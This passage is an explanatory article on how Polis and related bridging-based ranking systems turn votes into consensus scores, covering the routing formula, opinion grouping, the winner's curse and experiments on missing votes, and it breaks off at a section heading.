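# Apparent consensus in Polis and other systems that rank statements by cross-group agreement

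## How Polis turns votes into a consensus score

Polis is an open-source web application that collects opinions from large groups of people. Participants read short statements one at a time and respond to each with agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply to one another, but they can add statements for others to vote on. Polis uses the votes to sort participants into groups who voted alike, and it scores each statement by its level of agreement across all the groups. Work on the software began in 2012, and a nonprofit called the Computational Democracy Project now maintains it. According to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), people have used it in thousands of conversations (the Polis name for one such exercise) tied to policy-making.

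Suppose a city runs a conversation on housing, and the final report lists ten statements that every group supports. Those statements are on the list because someone wrote them, someone else approved them, the software showed them to enough people, and a formula ranked them above perhaps a hundred others. If the same residents had voted on a different hundred statements, the list might have had only two. A council member who concludes from the report that the public agrees about housing could be right, but the list alone doesn't show it.

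Extinction Rebellion's *post assembly polis report*, written after one of the climate protest movement's assemblies, found consensus on almost all of its 34 statements. The report concludes that the statements were "fairly undivisive". This wording is careful because it leaves open how the same people would have voted on other statements. Fewer than 60% of participants chose agree on 14 of the 34, so some of the statements counted as consensus had fairly lukewarm support.

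Readers need to know what happens between the first statement and the final list to judge how much of the agreement in such a report reflects people's views and how much comes from the choice of statements.

### Writing and admitting statements

The convener, the person or body that sets up a conversation, writes a short description of the topic, chooses the settings and usually supplies some opening statements, called seed statements. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), the developers' own account of their method, says that seeding helps set the tenor of the conversation and gives the first participants something to vote on. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined the vote records of 119 conversations and found that conveners wrote a median of 23 seed statements before opening. The first participant to write a statement has therefore probably seen several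 examples already.

Participants' own statements then join the statement pool, which contains everything open to voting, under one of two moderation settings. If strict moderation is on, participants see a new statement only after the convener accepts it; otherwise, it appears immediately and the convener can remove it later. If people have already voted on a removed statement, the software blanks out those votes before it computes the groups. Participants are never told whether their statements were accepted. The convener can't edit a statement, so changing its wording requires rejecting the original and submitting a replacement.

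Moderation can remove a large share of the statements people submit. The best-known Polis conversation, held in Taiwan in 2015 as part of a public process called vTaiwan, was about how to regulate Uber. Small and colleagues report that close to 2,000 people took part and about 100 of them submitted nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed those that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, which left 98 in the final analysis. Removing repeats saves everyone's time, but it means that a complaint thirty people submitted can take up one line in the report, the same as a complaint from one person. The number of agreed statements on a theme is therefore a poor guide to how many people cared about it.

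Polis automatically records an agree vote for each statement's author, on the assumption that authors support what they submit. For a seed statement, it records this vote under the convener's ID. Gelauff points out that authors never get the chance to vote on their own statement, even if they wrote it to see others reject it. The automatic vote hardly matters for a statement with eighty votes, but it does for one with three.

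### Which statement a participant sees next

The median conversation in Gelauff's collection had 128 statements, and participants cast around 32 votes each, so most people never see most of the statements. Polis chooses which ones to show each participant using a rule it calls comment routing. The rule picks the next statement at random from those the participant has not yet voted on. Each statement's chance of being picked is its priority divided by the sum of the priorities of all those statements.

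The priority formula appears in the developers' 2021 paper, and Gelauff traced it in the source code. Write A for the agree votes a statement has so far, P for its passes and S for all its votes, passes included. Two smoothed rates come first:

$$a = \frac{A+1}{S+2}, \qquad p = \frac{P+1}{S+2}$$

With E for what Polis calls the statement's extremity, the priority is

$$\text{priority} = \left[\, a\,(1-p)\,(1+E)\,\left(1 + 8\cdot 2^{-S/5}\right) \right]^2$$

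The factor *a* is the estimated agreement rate. The developers included it to favour statements that build consensus, and it shrinks towards zero for a statement that nobody supports.

The factor *1 − p* falls as passes accumulate. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* treats frequent passes as a sign of unclear phrasing, irrelevance or lack of focus, but acknowledges that an expert's technical statement might also draw passes. A pass also counts in S but not in A, so it lowers *a* as well.

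Extremity (E) measures how strongly a statement separates people. Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map of opinion, and E is the distance from its centre to where Polis would place someone who agreed with this statement and voted on nothing else. E is large when agreeing with the statement strongly indicates which side someone is on.

The last factor favours new statements. It is 9 for a statement without votes, 5 after five votes, 3 after ten and 2 after fifteen, and it approaches 1 as more votes come in. Polis then squares the whole product, which increases the relative differences between statements.

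Some worked values, all with extremity set to zero, show how these pieces combine:

| Votes so far | *a* | *1 − p* | Newness factor | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 9 | 5.06 |
| 10 agree | 11/12 | 11/12 | 3 | 6.35 |
| 5 agree, 5 disagree | 1/2 | 11/12 | 3 | 1.89 |
| 10 disagree | 1/12 | 11/12 | 3 | 0.053 |
| 10 pass | 1/12 | 1/12 | 3 | 0.0004 |
| 30 agree | 31/32 | 31/32 | 1.125 | 1.11 |
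| 30 disagree | 1/32 | 31/32 | 1.125 | 0.0012 |

A statement with ten agrees and one with ten disagrees differ only in *a*, which is eleven times larger for the agreed statement. Squaring makes its priority 121 times as high. After thirty unanimous votes on each, the ratio in *a* is 31 and the ratio in priority is 961. Gelauff gives both figures, holding extremity constant. That assumption matters little here, because a unanimous statement cannot separate participants, whether they all agree or all disagree.

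Extremity, as well as agreement, can bring a statement more voters. In the table, the evenly split statement has less than a third of the unanimous statement's priority, but an extremity of about 0.83 would make the two equal. This is why The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* can describe divisive statements as more likely to appear. The formula gives low priority to statements that most people reject and to those that most people pass on. Their priority cannot reach zero, but a statement that gets a few passes from its first readers may not be shown again for a long time.

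This changes how many votes each statement gets, so some scores rest on many votes and others on very few. It does not add agree votes to any statement, because each statement's score depends on the votes of the people who saw it. Participants also see popular statements far more often than unpopular ones, and may adjust the statements they write accordingly.

This formula describes only conversations held between January 2018 and March 2025 or since July 2026. Before 2018, Polis gave every statement an equal chance of being shown, so the Uber conversation had no weighted routing. Between March 2025 and July 2026, a bug in the source code made the chances equal again. Even when the formula applies, conveners can choose to show seed statements first. They can also mark background items such as "I own a cat" as meta-statements, which have a fixed priority of 49 and so tend to come up early.

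### From votes to opinion groups

The votes form a large table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree counts as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells are empty. Polis fills each empty cell with the average of the votes that the statement did receive, so if eight people agreed and two disagreed, everyone who never saw the statement gets a 0.6. These filled-in values help to place people on the map and play no part in the consensus score itself. Polis also drops participants with fewer than seven votes, because they would all clump together in the middle. (Gelauff notes an exception for people who had voted on everything available.)

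Polis then runs principal components analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions along which the rows of a table differ most. It uses the two strongest directions as the axes of its map. In the Uber conversation, the first axis ran from people who favoured Uber to people who opposed it, and it captured 22% of the variation in the votes. The second seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation and captured 6.2%. The map left out the remaining variation, nearly three quarters of the total, which included whatever else the participants disagreed about.

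People with few votes still land too near the centre, because most of their row is averages. Polis corrects for this by multiplying each person's distance from the centre by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements that person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 statements out of 100 ends up twice as far out. The developers admit that this correction can move people too far, now that routing tends to show the most revealing statements first.

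Polis then divides the participants on this map into groups with k-means. This method places a chosen number of centre points, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each point to the average position of its members, and repeats until little changes. To save computation, Polis first forms about a hundred small clusters and then groups those. It tries every number of groups from two to five and keeps the one with the best silhouette coefficient, a measure of how close participants are to their own group compared with the others. A new number has to score best four times in a row before Polis adopts it, which stops the display from switching back and forth between two groups and three.

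The range starts at two, so this procedure will divide even a crowd that barely disagrees. The grouping also depends on the order of events, because each update starts from the result of the last one. When Gelauff clustered the final votes of 112 conversations from scratch, he got the same number of groups as Polis had reported in 70 of them, more in 33 and fewer in 9. He does not say that the new numbers are better, and there may be no correct number. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* says that there is no one right way to find groups in a conversation. The choice of grouping still affects the consensus score, because the score has one factor for each group.

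### The consensus score

Polis calls the score group-informed consensus (the 2021 paper says group-aware consensus). For each group, take the number of agree votes on the statement and add 1, then divide by the number of all votes on it in that group plus 2. Then multiply the results:

$$\text{consensus} = \prod_{g} \frac{\text{agrees}_g + 1}{\text{votes}_g + 2}$$

The added 1 and 2 keep small numbers of votes from producing extreme estimates. A group in which nobody has voted on the statement gets 1/2, and a group with a single agree vote gets 2/3 instead of 1. In a small group, that single vote may be the one Polis recorded for the statement's author.

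Suppose two groups vote on the statement that every driver should carry liability insurance. In the larger group, 47 of 58 voters agreed. Adding 1 to the agreements and 2 to the votes gives 48/60, or 0.80. In the smaller group, 29 of 38 agreed, which gives 30/40, or 0.75. The score is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. Passes count as votes, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

Across both groups, 76 of the 96 voters agreed, or 79%. If those 76 votes had come from all 58 voters in the larger group and only 18 in the smaller, the overall percentage would have been the same, but the score would have dropped to 0.47. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* presents the score as a guard against the tyranny of the majority, since one small group united in opposition can keep a statement from scoring high. The project's reasoning, given in passing in a to-do list,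 is that even 90% agreement could hide an important minority view. *Group Informed Consensus* also warns that the score can vary significantly depending on how the groups turn out. Multiplying agreement rates has odder consequences too, which this example is too simple to show.

Group-informed consensus is an early example of what people now call bridging-based ranking, which ranks an item highly when people who usually disagree with each other endorse it. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) explain in *Bridging Systems* that most social media feeds, in simplified terms, instead rank a post highly for a user when similar users liked it, whatever everyone else thought.

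Polis is one of the main users of bridging-based ranking. Another is Remesh, a deliberation platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya. As Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, set out, Remesh usually starts from groups fixed in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians, and scores a statement by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. The third is Twitter's Birdwatch, since renamed Community Notes, which attaches user-written context to misleading posts and places its raters on a continuous scale instead of in groups. Megill, Barry and Small (2022), in *"Coherent Mode" for the World's Public Square*, treat it as a descendant of Polis. (Megill and Small are co-founders of the Computational Democracy Project, so they have a stake in the family tree.)

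### What the report contains

The automatic report lets readers sort statements by group-informed consensus. It also lists the statements that distinguish each group from the rest. Polis estimates how likely a member of the group is to agree with a statement, using the same added 1 and 2, and divides that by the estimate for everyone outside the group. It then weights the result by how certain the difference is. In the Uber conversation, these lists showed that one group complained of unfair competition and lax regulation, while the other praised Uber's service and drivers.

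So a Polis report does show disagreement. One plot places every statement as a dot on a scale from consensus to divisive. The Computational Democracy Project's *Polis* describes the usual next step, in which stakeholders, citizens or decision-makers discuss both kinds of statement. When readers see only ten agreed statements, the most likely explanation is that whoever summarised the report left the rest out.

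The plot needs careful reading. On GitHub, a user named phoqui asked in *Divisiveness/consensus metric in automatic report* how Polis measures divisiveness. Polis replied that the scale shows extremity, the same quantity used in the routing formula. It measures how well a statement predicts someone's place on the map, not how evenly the votes split. A statement that divides people down the middle can therefore sit at the consensus end if the split is unrelated to the two main axes. The reply acknowledged that the scale's name had confused people and said the team was considering a change. This may partly explain why most of the 34 statements in Extinction Rebellion's report sat at the consensus end of a similar plot, although well over a third of the statements had drawn agreement from fewer than 60% of participants.

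### Three claims that share one word

A reader could take "consensus" in a Polis report to mean that both groups accept a statement, that the participants agree on most of the issue, or that the wider public would agree. The score is direct evidence only of the first. If each group has cast enough votes and the groups match a real division, a high score is decent evidence that people on both sides will accept the statement. Regulators can act on this kind of agreement. In Taiwan, for example, supporters and opponents of Uber both wanted drivers to carry liability insurance.

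The Uber conversation illustrates why agreement on most of the issue is a much larger claim. Both groups called for fair regulation, but they disagreed about whether Uber was already sufficiently regulated. Both put safety first, but they disagreed about whether Uber's drivers were the safer ones. Small and colleagues remark that several of the topics with majority support became divisive when framed differently. Each of these topics could supply one statement for the consensus list and another for the divisive list, so the length of each list depended on how many statements of each sort people wrote and moderators kept. To show that participants agreed on most of the issue, someone would first have to show that the pool of statements covered the issue and represented the contested parts roughly in proportion to their real weight, which the formula does not check.

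A list of accepted statements may not form a coherent position. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) quotes Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city and gave up on Polis after one trial. He wrote that in that trial "there were no substantive connections between the statements", and he doubted that consensus was the right word for the result. Polis uses only the votes, so it cannot detect whether two popular statements support each other, conflict, or concern different things.

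Whether the wider public would agree depends on who took part. The organisers of the Uber conversation recruited people by inviting stakeholder groups, including taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and through paid and unpaid posts on social media. The seven-vote rule left 1,238 people. The organisers judged this sufficient because it was at least as large as the sample in an ordinary opinion poll, but a poll can represent a country because of how it selects people, and a large number of volunteers does not make up for the lack of such selection. Megill and colleagues name an incomplete or biased map as the main risk in using Polis results. For the system they proposed to Twitter, they wanted demographically balanced random samples as a base layer, analysed separately from other people who chose to join.

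## What the scoring formulas reward and leave out

With two large groups, the consensus score has a simple meaning. Pick one person at random from each group, and the score is the chance that both of them agreed with the statement. If 80% of each group agreed, the chance is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. (The 1 and 2 that Polis adds to the vote counts barely matter in large groups, so the sums below ignore them until the numbers get small.)

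The table sets this product beside max-min agreement, the name for the lowest-group score that Remesh uses.

| Agreement in each group | Product | Max-min agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80% | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 60%, 60% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 100%, 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50%, 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100%, 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10%, 10% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 80% in each of five groups | 0.33 | 0.80 |

A statement that half of each group supports gets a product of 0.25, and so does a statement supported by everyone in one group and a quarter of the other. In the first case, the issue cuts across the divide that Polis found, and a mediator would want to know what separates people inside each group. In the second, the dispute is an ordinary one between the two groups. A reader has to look up each group's rate to tell the two cases apart.

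Max-min agreement does give these two cases different scores, 0.50 and 0.25. Its weakness is that it ignores every group's agreement rate except the lowest. If two groups both support a statement at 60% and support in one rises to 100%, the score stays at 0.60.

### The number and size of the groups

The product shrinks as the number of groups grows, because more people have to agree at once. With 80% support in every group, a statement scores 0.64 with two groups, 0.51 with three and 0.33 with five. If a convener counts anything above 0.60 as consensus, a statement needs about 77% support in each group when there are two groups and about 90% when there are five.

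Scores from different conversations are therefore comparable only if the number of groups is the same. It often is, since 85 of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a reported number had two groups, while 20 had three and nine had four or five. But the number can also change during a conversation, which makes every score drop or jump even if nobody has changed a vote.

Max-min agreement has no such shrinkage built in, but chance produces a similar effect. If five groups each truly support a statement at 80%, and 20 votes are collected from each, the lowest observed rate will average about 69%, because at least one group will usually come out low by chance. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues ran into this problem when they used Remesh with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders (*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, 2025). They counted many demographic groups, and Remesh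 predicts the votes that participants did not cast, so a wrong prediction for one subgroup could exclude a statement that bridged the main divide. They kept a second list, scored by the Community Notes method, to catch such statements.

Scores depend on which groups form as well as how many there are. Blair and colleagues applied the Polis procedure to ballots from the 2007 French presidential election, on which 2,836 voters had marked every candidate they approved of. Bayrou, a centrist whom 47% approved of, came 11th out of 12. Laguiller scored highest, although Bayrou had more approvers and his approvers disagreed more with each other about the other candidates. Blair and colleagues attribute this to the particular grouping. A plausible explanation is that Polis forms its groups from the same votes it then scores, so a candidate whom about half the voters approve of can help separate the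 groups.

Neither formula accounts for group size. Blair and colleagues work through an odd consequence this has for the product. Suppose one group has 70 people and the other has 30, and 60 of the 100 approve of a statement.

| Approvers in the group of 70 | Approvers in the group of 30 | Agreement rates | Product | Max-min agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 18 | 60%, 60% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 30 | 43%, 100% | 0.43 | 0.43 |

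The two rules rank these statements in opposite orders. The product favors the lopsided statement, which 40 of the 70 people in the larger group do not support, because it has more cross-group pairs in which both people approve. Of the 70 × 30 = 2,100 possible pairs, both people approve in 30 × 30 = 900 for the lopsided statement and 42 × 18 = 756 for the even one. For a fixed number of approvers, the product is highest when the same *number* of people approve in each group, and max-min agreement is highest when the same *share* do.

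It isn't obvious which is right, since someone who wants as many connections as possible across a divide might prefer the 900 pairs. But most readers of a consensus list would assume that each group mostly accepts the statements on it, and a high rank on the product does not guarantee that.

Ignoring group size also gives small groups a very strong veto. In a conversation with groups of 480, 480 and 40 people, a statement with unanimous support in both large groups and four supporters in the small one has the agreement of 96% of participants, but scores 0.10. A statement with 75% support in every group scores 0.42. The Computational Democracy Project designed the score to favour statements with 70–80% support in every group over statements that a couple of large groups could push through on their own.

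### A list of winners from any pool

Suppose both groups support 30 of a pool's 100 statements by a wide margin, and the report prints the ten statements with the highest scores. All ten come from those 30, so every statement on the list shows agreement. The list would look much the same if the groups agreed on 12 statements, or 90. Because its length is a choice about how much to print, a reader learns from it only that the pool held at least ten such statements.

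Adding or removing statements can easily change the share of agreed statements in the whole pool, though this share seems like a better measure. Suppose 30 of 100 statements have support from both groups. If participants add 20 agreeable statements, such as "Housing policy should be fair", and both groups support them all, the share rises from 30% to 42% (50 of 120) without anyone changing their mind. If moderators also reject 20 contested statements as off-topic, it reaches 50%.

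Adding agreeable statements can make the list less useful too. If 95% of each group agrees that housing policy should be fair, that statement scores 0.90. Each new platitude like this pushes more specific statements down the ranking, such as the liability insurance requirement that scored 0.60 in the earlier example. Twenty of them would push that requirement out of the top ten. The conversation would then appear to have more consensus, but the regulator would have less to act on.

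The ten statements may also repeat one another. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares rules for choosing a short list from opinions about protest that Americans had written on Remesh. It counts two opinions as redundant when nearly the same people approved of both. On short lists, rules based on broad approval typically picked more redundant opinions than rules designed to represent different sets of people. On questions where most opinions were popular, redundancy rose quickly under every rule tested. A list of ten agreed statements might therefore contain only three or four separate agreements, especially when most opinions on the topic are popular.

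### Winning by luck

Even the individual scores at the top of the list are probably too high. Suppose each of 200 statements has exactly 60% support in both groups. If everyone voted on everything, all 200 would score 0.36. But if each statement gets only 15 votes from each group, some will by chance reach voters who are unusually likely to agree, and those statements will top the list with scores above 0.36.

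The best of the 200 will typically have 13 agrees out of 15 in one group and 12 out of 15 in the other. With the added 1 and 2, which do matter at these numbers, its score is

$$\frac{14}{17} \times \frac{13}{17} \approx 0.63$$

This is the score a statement would get if about 79% of each group agreed. (Without the added numbers, the average top score would be about 0.69, which corresponds to 83%.) The tenth-best statement will typically score about 0.50, as if 71% of each group agreed. A reader would see a ranked list of ten statements that seem to have solid support in both groups, but the order is due to chance, and none of the ten is any more popular than the 190 below them.

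Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) explains that choosing the candidate with the best observed result biases that result upwards and makes the usual margins of error invalid for it. Even with only two statements of equal true support, if the scores are noisy, the higher one will on average be above the truth, because the luckier statement gets picked. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same problem in randomised experiments, derives the bias from the fact that the average of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest of the averages. The bias grows with more statements and with fewer votes on each.

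Fifteen votes per group is fairly low for Polis. In the median conversation that Gelauff studied, a statement received about 79 votes, or roughly 40 per group if there are two groups of similar size. With 40 votes per group, the highest-scoring of 200 statements with equal true support would still score around 0.55, which suggests 74% support when the true figure is 60%. In a quarter of the conversations, statements averaged about 51 votes or fewer. Routing also spreads votes unevenly, so some statements in any conversation will have far fewer votes than the average.

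The example is a worst case, because real statements differ in how popular they are. When a few statements have much higher true support than the rest, they will usually rank at the top, and luck will account for less of their lead. Very high scores are also unlikely to occur by chance. With 15 votes per group and 60% true support, a pool of 200 statements would produce a score above 0.80 only about once in a thousand conversations. Scores between about 0.5 and 0.7 call for caution when they come from a long list of statements with few votes each.

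### What the filter removes

When both groups reject a statement, they agree with each other, but these formulas give the statement a low score. If 90% of each group disagrees with "The city should sell its public housing" and the other 10% agree, the statement scores 0.01. With the same voters, "The city should keep its public housing" could score 0.81, assuming they flip their votes when the wording flips, as Blair and colleagues expect of a rational voter. A shared view can therefore be missing from the list because nobody phrased it as something to support.

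The rest of the Polis report only partly makes up for this. A statement that everybody rejects distinguishes no group, so it doesn't belong on the lists for each group. According to Small and colleagues, those lists include disagreements only if the group has no distinctive agreements. The statement should appear near the consensus end of the dot plot, but a reader would have to look for it there.

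The formulas also miss trade-offs, because they score each statement separately. Suppose 95% of tenants and 10% of landlords want a cap on rents, while 95% of landlords and 10% of tenants want faster building permits. Each proposal scores about 0.10. A deal combining them might get 75% support in both groups and score 0.56, but only if somebody wrote it as a single statement. The Polis interface discourages this by asking participants for "a stand-alone idea" in no more than 140 characters. Two popular proposals can also compete for the same money, and separate votes on each don't show which one people would choose.

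The scoring also leaves out strong claims by a minority. A small group can block a statement by rejecting it, but it cannot promote one without support from the other groups. If a group of 40 unanimously wants wheelchair ramps and 20% of each of two larger groups agree, the score is 1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the small group's main demand goes unreported.

Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, give the example of a forum for fans of two rival basketball teams, the Celtics and the Knicks. The only posts that interest both sides might be about Kadeem Allen, who has played for both teams, so a bridging score would fill the page with posts about him. They worry more that bridging could give more visibility to moderate comments and fail to represent people with more ideological views.

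They tested how many people such a list leaves out, using ten questions about campus protests from two Remesh sessions of about 300 people each. For each question, they picked the eight comments with the highest max-min agreement across left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants. On average, 15% of participants approved of none of the eight. They then added a requirement that whenever at least an eighth of the participants all approved of the same comment, at least one of them had to approve of something on the list. This cut the share left out to 4%, and the total max-min score of the selected comments fell by only about 6%.

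Remesh predicted many of the votes in this test, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The test is still good evidence that a list can accidentally leave out a sizeable minority when it could have included most of them with little loss. Max-min agreement left out slightly fewer people than simple popularity, which left out 18%. Hafid and colleagues, using some of the same data, also found that bridging left out fewer people than popularity, but typically more than the rules built for representation.

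The scores don't measure how much people care. Someone who mildly likes an idea and someone whose livelihood depends on it each count as one agree vote. A proposal can score 0.64 with 80% lukewarm support in each group, even if the other 20% expect it to ruin them. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that their own alternative scores, which also use only votes, mix ideological distance, the importance of the issue to the voter and strategic voting. Small and colleagues concede a related point about priorities when they describe All Our Ideas, a tool that makes people choose between pairs of statements, as ideal for deciding between ideas that participants generally agree with but rank differently.

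### Why a filter for common ground can be useful anyway

Defenders of bridging scores can reasonably reply to much of this criticism that the scores are meant to leave out disagreement. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) used max-min agreement to pick the points from which they drafted policies. They justify this by comparison with peace negotiations, where negotiators look for common ground first because it often makes the harder issues surmountable. Konya and colleagues accept that final agreements usually go further and include trade-offs between the sides. On this view, the consensus list is a starting point and shouldn't be criticised for leaving out the bargaining that comes later.

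This is a good defence of the claim that people on both sides accept a particular statement. Negotiators looking for a first agenda item don't need to know how many other items would have failed. They do need to check each group's agreement rate, because of cases like the 43% and 100% split. They also need to check how many votes each rate is based on, because of the winner's curse.

The same defence does not support the claim that participants agree on most of the issue, because a filter for agreement will find some agreement in almost any pool of statements, however bitter the rest of the conversation was. It also does not support the claim that the wider public would agree.

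## Experiments on how missing votes change the ranking

Polis usually ranks statements with most of the possible votes missing. Blair and colleagues examined the Polis conversations in PrefLib, an online library of voting data, and found that participants cast 15.5% of the possible votes in the median conversation, a share called the observation rate. If every participant had voted on every statement, the top ten statements might have been different.

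Blair and colleagues took elections with complete ballots, deleted some of the votes and measured how much the rankings changed. Polis records can't show this effect, because nobody knows how people would have voted on statements they never saw.

### Deleting votes from complete ballots

The ballots come from experiments at French polling stations during the presidential elections of 2002 and 2007. Alongside their official vote, people could fill in a second ballot and approve of as many candidates as they liked. The 2002 data cover 2,597 voters and 16 candidates, and the 2007 data cover 2,836 voters and 12 candidates. According to PrefLib's *2002 French Presidental Election* (2017), over 75% of those who turned out in 2002 took part.

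Blair and colleagues kept between 5% and 95% of the votes, in steps of five points, with 20 trials at each rate. They removed votes in two ways, at random and by simulating Polis's routing formula, which gave some candidates many more votes than others.

In every trial they ranked the candidates by the Polis score and by two scores of their own, pairwise disagreement and *p*-mean. Each of these two is calculated by splitting the voters into those who approved of a candidate and those who did not, repeating this for every candidate and averaging the results, so neither depends on a single set of groups.

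They used Kendall's tau to compare each ranking with the one that the same score gave on the complete ballots. Tau is calculated by subtracting the number of candidate pairs that are in opposite orders in the two rankings from the number that are in the same order, then dividing by the total number of pairs (66 for 12 candidates). It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for exactly reversed rankings. A tau of 0.5 means that three quarters of the pairs kept their order.

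With random deletion, the two new scores stayed close to their complete rankings, while the Polis score got noticeably worse once fewer than half the votes remained. The difference was larger with simulated routing. At low observation rates, the Polis score's tau was negative in both elections, so its ranking tended to be the reverse of the one it gave with all the votes.

Readers of a consensus list care most about the top, so Blair and colleagues also counted how often each score found its own true winner. Pairwise disagreement did best overall. The Polis score did about as well as *p*-mean in 2002 but much worse in 2007.

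They suggest that the Polis score does badly when votes are scarce because it depends heavily on one grouping of the voters, which then becomes unreliable. The result looks alarming at first, because a typical Polis conversation has an observation rate well inside the range where the score did badly.

### How the unifying candidate came eleventh

On the complete 2007 ballots, the Polis score ranked the centrist Bayrou 11th out of 12, so missing votes can't explain his low rank. Both new scores ranked him first. On the complete 2002 ballots, the Polis score did better and gave the same winner as *p*-mean.

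Blair and colleagues' chart names the Polis winner as Laguiller, with 43% approval, which is almost certainly a labelling mistake. Baujard and Igersheim, who ran the 2007 experiment, report the original counts in *Framed Field Experiments on Approval Voting* (2010). Laguiller, a far-left candidate, had 250 approvals (9%), and Sarkozy, the main candidate of the right, had 1,216 (43%). The Polis score therefore ranked Sarkozy above Bayrou.

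Baujard and Igersheim also counted how many voters approved of each pair of candidates, so we can work out what probably happened. Bayrou had the support of 48% of the voters who approved of Sarkozy and 49% of those who approved of Royal, the main candidate of the left, so he bridged the two groups almost evenly. The table shows the product of the two groups' approval rates under two ways of dividing the same voters.

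| Groups | Bayrou | Sarkozy | Royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkozy's approvers and everyone else | 48% × 46% = 0.22 | 100% × 0% = 0 | 19% × 58% = 0.11 |
| Bayrou's approvers and everyone else | 100% × 0% = 0 | 44% × 42% = 0.18 | 43% × 40% = 0.17 |

Bayrou wins easily if the groups separate Sarkozy's supporters from everyone else. His score falls sharply if the groups instead follow opinion of Bayrou himself, because he then has no support in one of them. With the small amounts that Polis adds to the vote counts, this second split puts Sarkozy first, Royal second, Besancenot third, Voynet fourth and Bayrou 11th. Blair and colleagues report the same ranks, except with Laguiller's name in place of Sarkozy's, so their clustering very probably split the voters roughly by their opinion of Bayrou.

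The same thing could happen to a statement in Polis if about half the participants agree with it for reasons unrelated to their other views. It is less likely there, because one statement among a hundred influences the groups much less than one major candidate among twelve does.

### Seven votes out of twelve

The short ballot also makes the deletion results hard to apply to Polis. Blair and colleagues followed Polis in dropping anyone with fewer than seven votes before forming groups. In a conversation with 128 statements, a person can easily meet this threshold with most of their votes missing, but on a ballot with 12 candidates, a voter must keep 58% of their votes.

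If the rule applied to the thinned ballots, as their description implies, random deletion would have left roughly these numbers of voters to group:

| Votes kept | 2002 (of 2,597 voters) | 2007 (of 2,836 voters) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2,590 | 2,680 |
| 50% | 2,010 | 1,100 |
| 25% | 210 | 40 |
| 15% | 15 | 2 |

At 5%, no voter would have met the seven-vote minimum, so their program must have handled those trials differently. The new scores have no minimum and could use every remaining vote. The Polis score's decline when fewer than half the votes remain may therefore be due more to applying the minimum to a short ballot than to the effect of leaving 85% of a long table empty. People cast around 32 votes each in the median conversation that Gelauff studied, while a voter in the thinned 2007 election had fewer than two at the 15% rate.

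Low participation is still a problem in Polis. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) found a mean observation rate of 18.2% across 18 Polis data sets, and in many of them up to a third of voters had responded to only one statement, often their own. But Polis leaves these voters out of its groups, so the table it clusters is fuller than the whole data set.

In another respect, the elections were an easier test than Polis. Even with 15% of the votes, each candidate in 2007 had about 425, enough to estimate an approval rate well, while a typical Polis statement has about 79. So the elections were a hard test of the grouping step but barely tested the winner's curse.

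### Candidates are not statements

Voters in these elections approved of an average of 3.15 of 16 candidates in 2002 and 2.23 of 12 in 2007. No candidate in either data set had the approval of half the voters. In the 18 Polis data sets, by contrast, 56.3% of responses were approvals.

This difference may explain the negative correlations. A group in which nobody has voted on a candidate still contributes 1/2 to the Polis score. That is close to an average statement's agreement rate in Polis, but it was higher than any candidate's true approval rate in the French elections. An obscure candidate whom routing rarely showed could therefore outrank a popular one because it had too few votes. Grouping errors alone would probably scramble a ranking rather than reverse it.

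Blair and colleagues repeated the test on three small sets of complete ballots, two from a poster competition in San Sebastián and one from a choice of tutorials at a Czech university. Each set had between 60 and 82 voters, and its most popular item had at least 55% approval. The Polis score was nearly as robust to missing votes as the new scores, although it was poor at identifying the winner in one of the poster groups. This suggests that low approval rates may have caused some of the ranking errors in the election data, but the data sets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

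The French ballots also recorded approvals only, so an unmarked name did not necessarily mean opposition. In 2007 voters graded the candidates from 0 to 2 on the same sheet. Of those who did not approve of Bayrou, 42% gave him a 1 and another 6% gave him a 2. On Polis, many of these people would presumably have passed instead of disagreeing. That would have moved them on the map and could have changed the groups.

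The simulated routing may also have been slightly wrong. Blair and colleagues measured extremity with an imaginary voter who *disagrees*, because they read the source code that way. Gelauff points out that the Polis database stores an agree vote as −1 and a disagree vote as +1, which makes it easy to misread whether the imaginary voter in the code agrees or disagrees.

### Stable does not mean right

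Tau compares a score's ranking with missing votes to the same score's ranking on the complete ballots. The Polis score ranked Bayrou 11th on the complete ballots, so a trial with missing votes that put him first would have counted as a large error, even though most people would call that an improvement.

A score can also do well on this test while ignoring bridging altogether. In the *p*-mean score, the setting *p* controls how much weight is given to support being spread across groups. At *p* = 1 it is given no weight, and the score is just the share of voters who approve. Blair and colleagues tried several settings, including this one, and found that all of them kept their rankings about equally well when votes were missing, so plain popularity is about as stable as their bridging scores. Since they were testing their own proposals against an established rival, it would be good for someone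 else to repeat the comparison on data the team did not choose.

### The same votes in different groups

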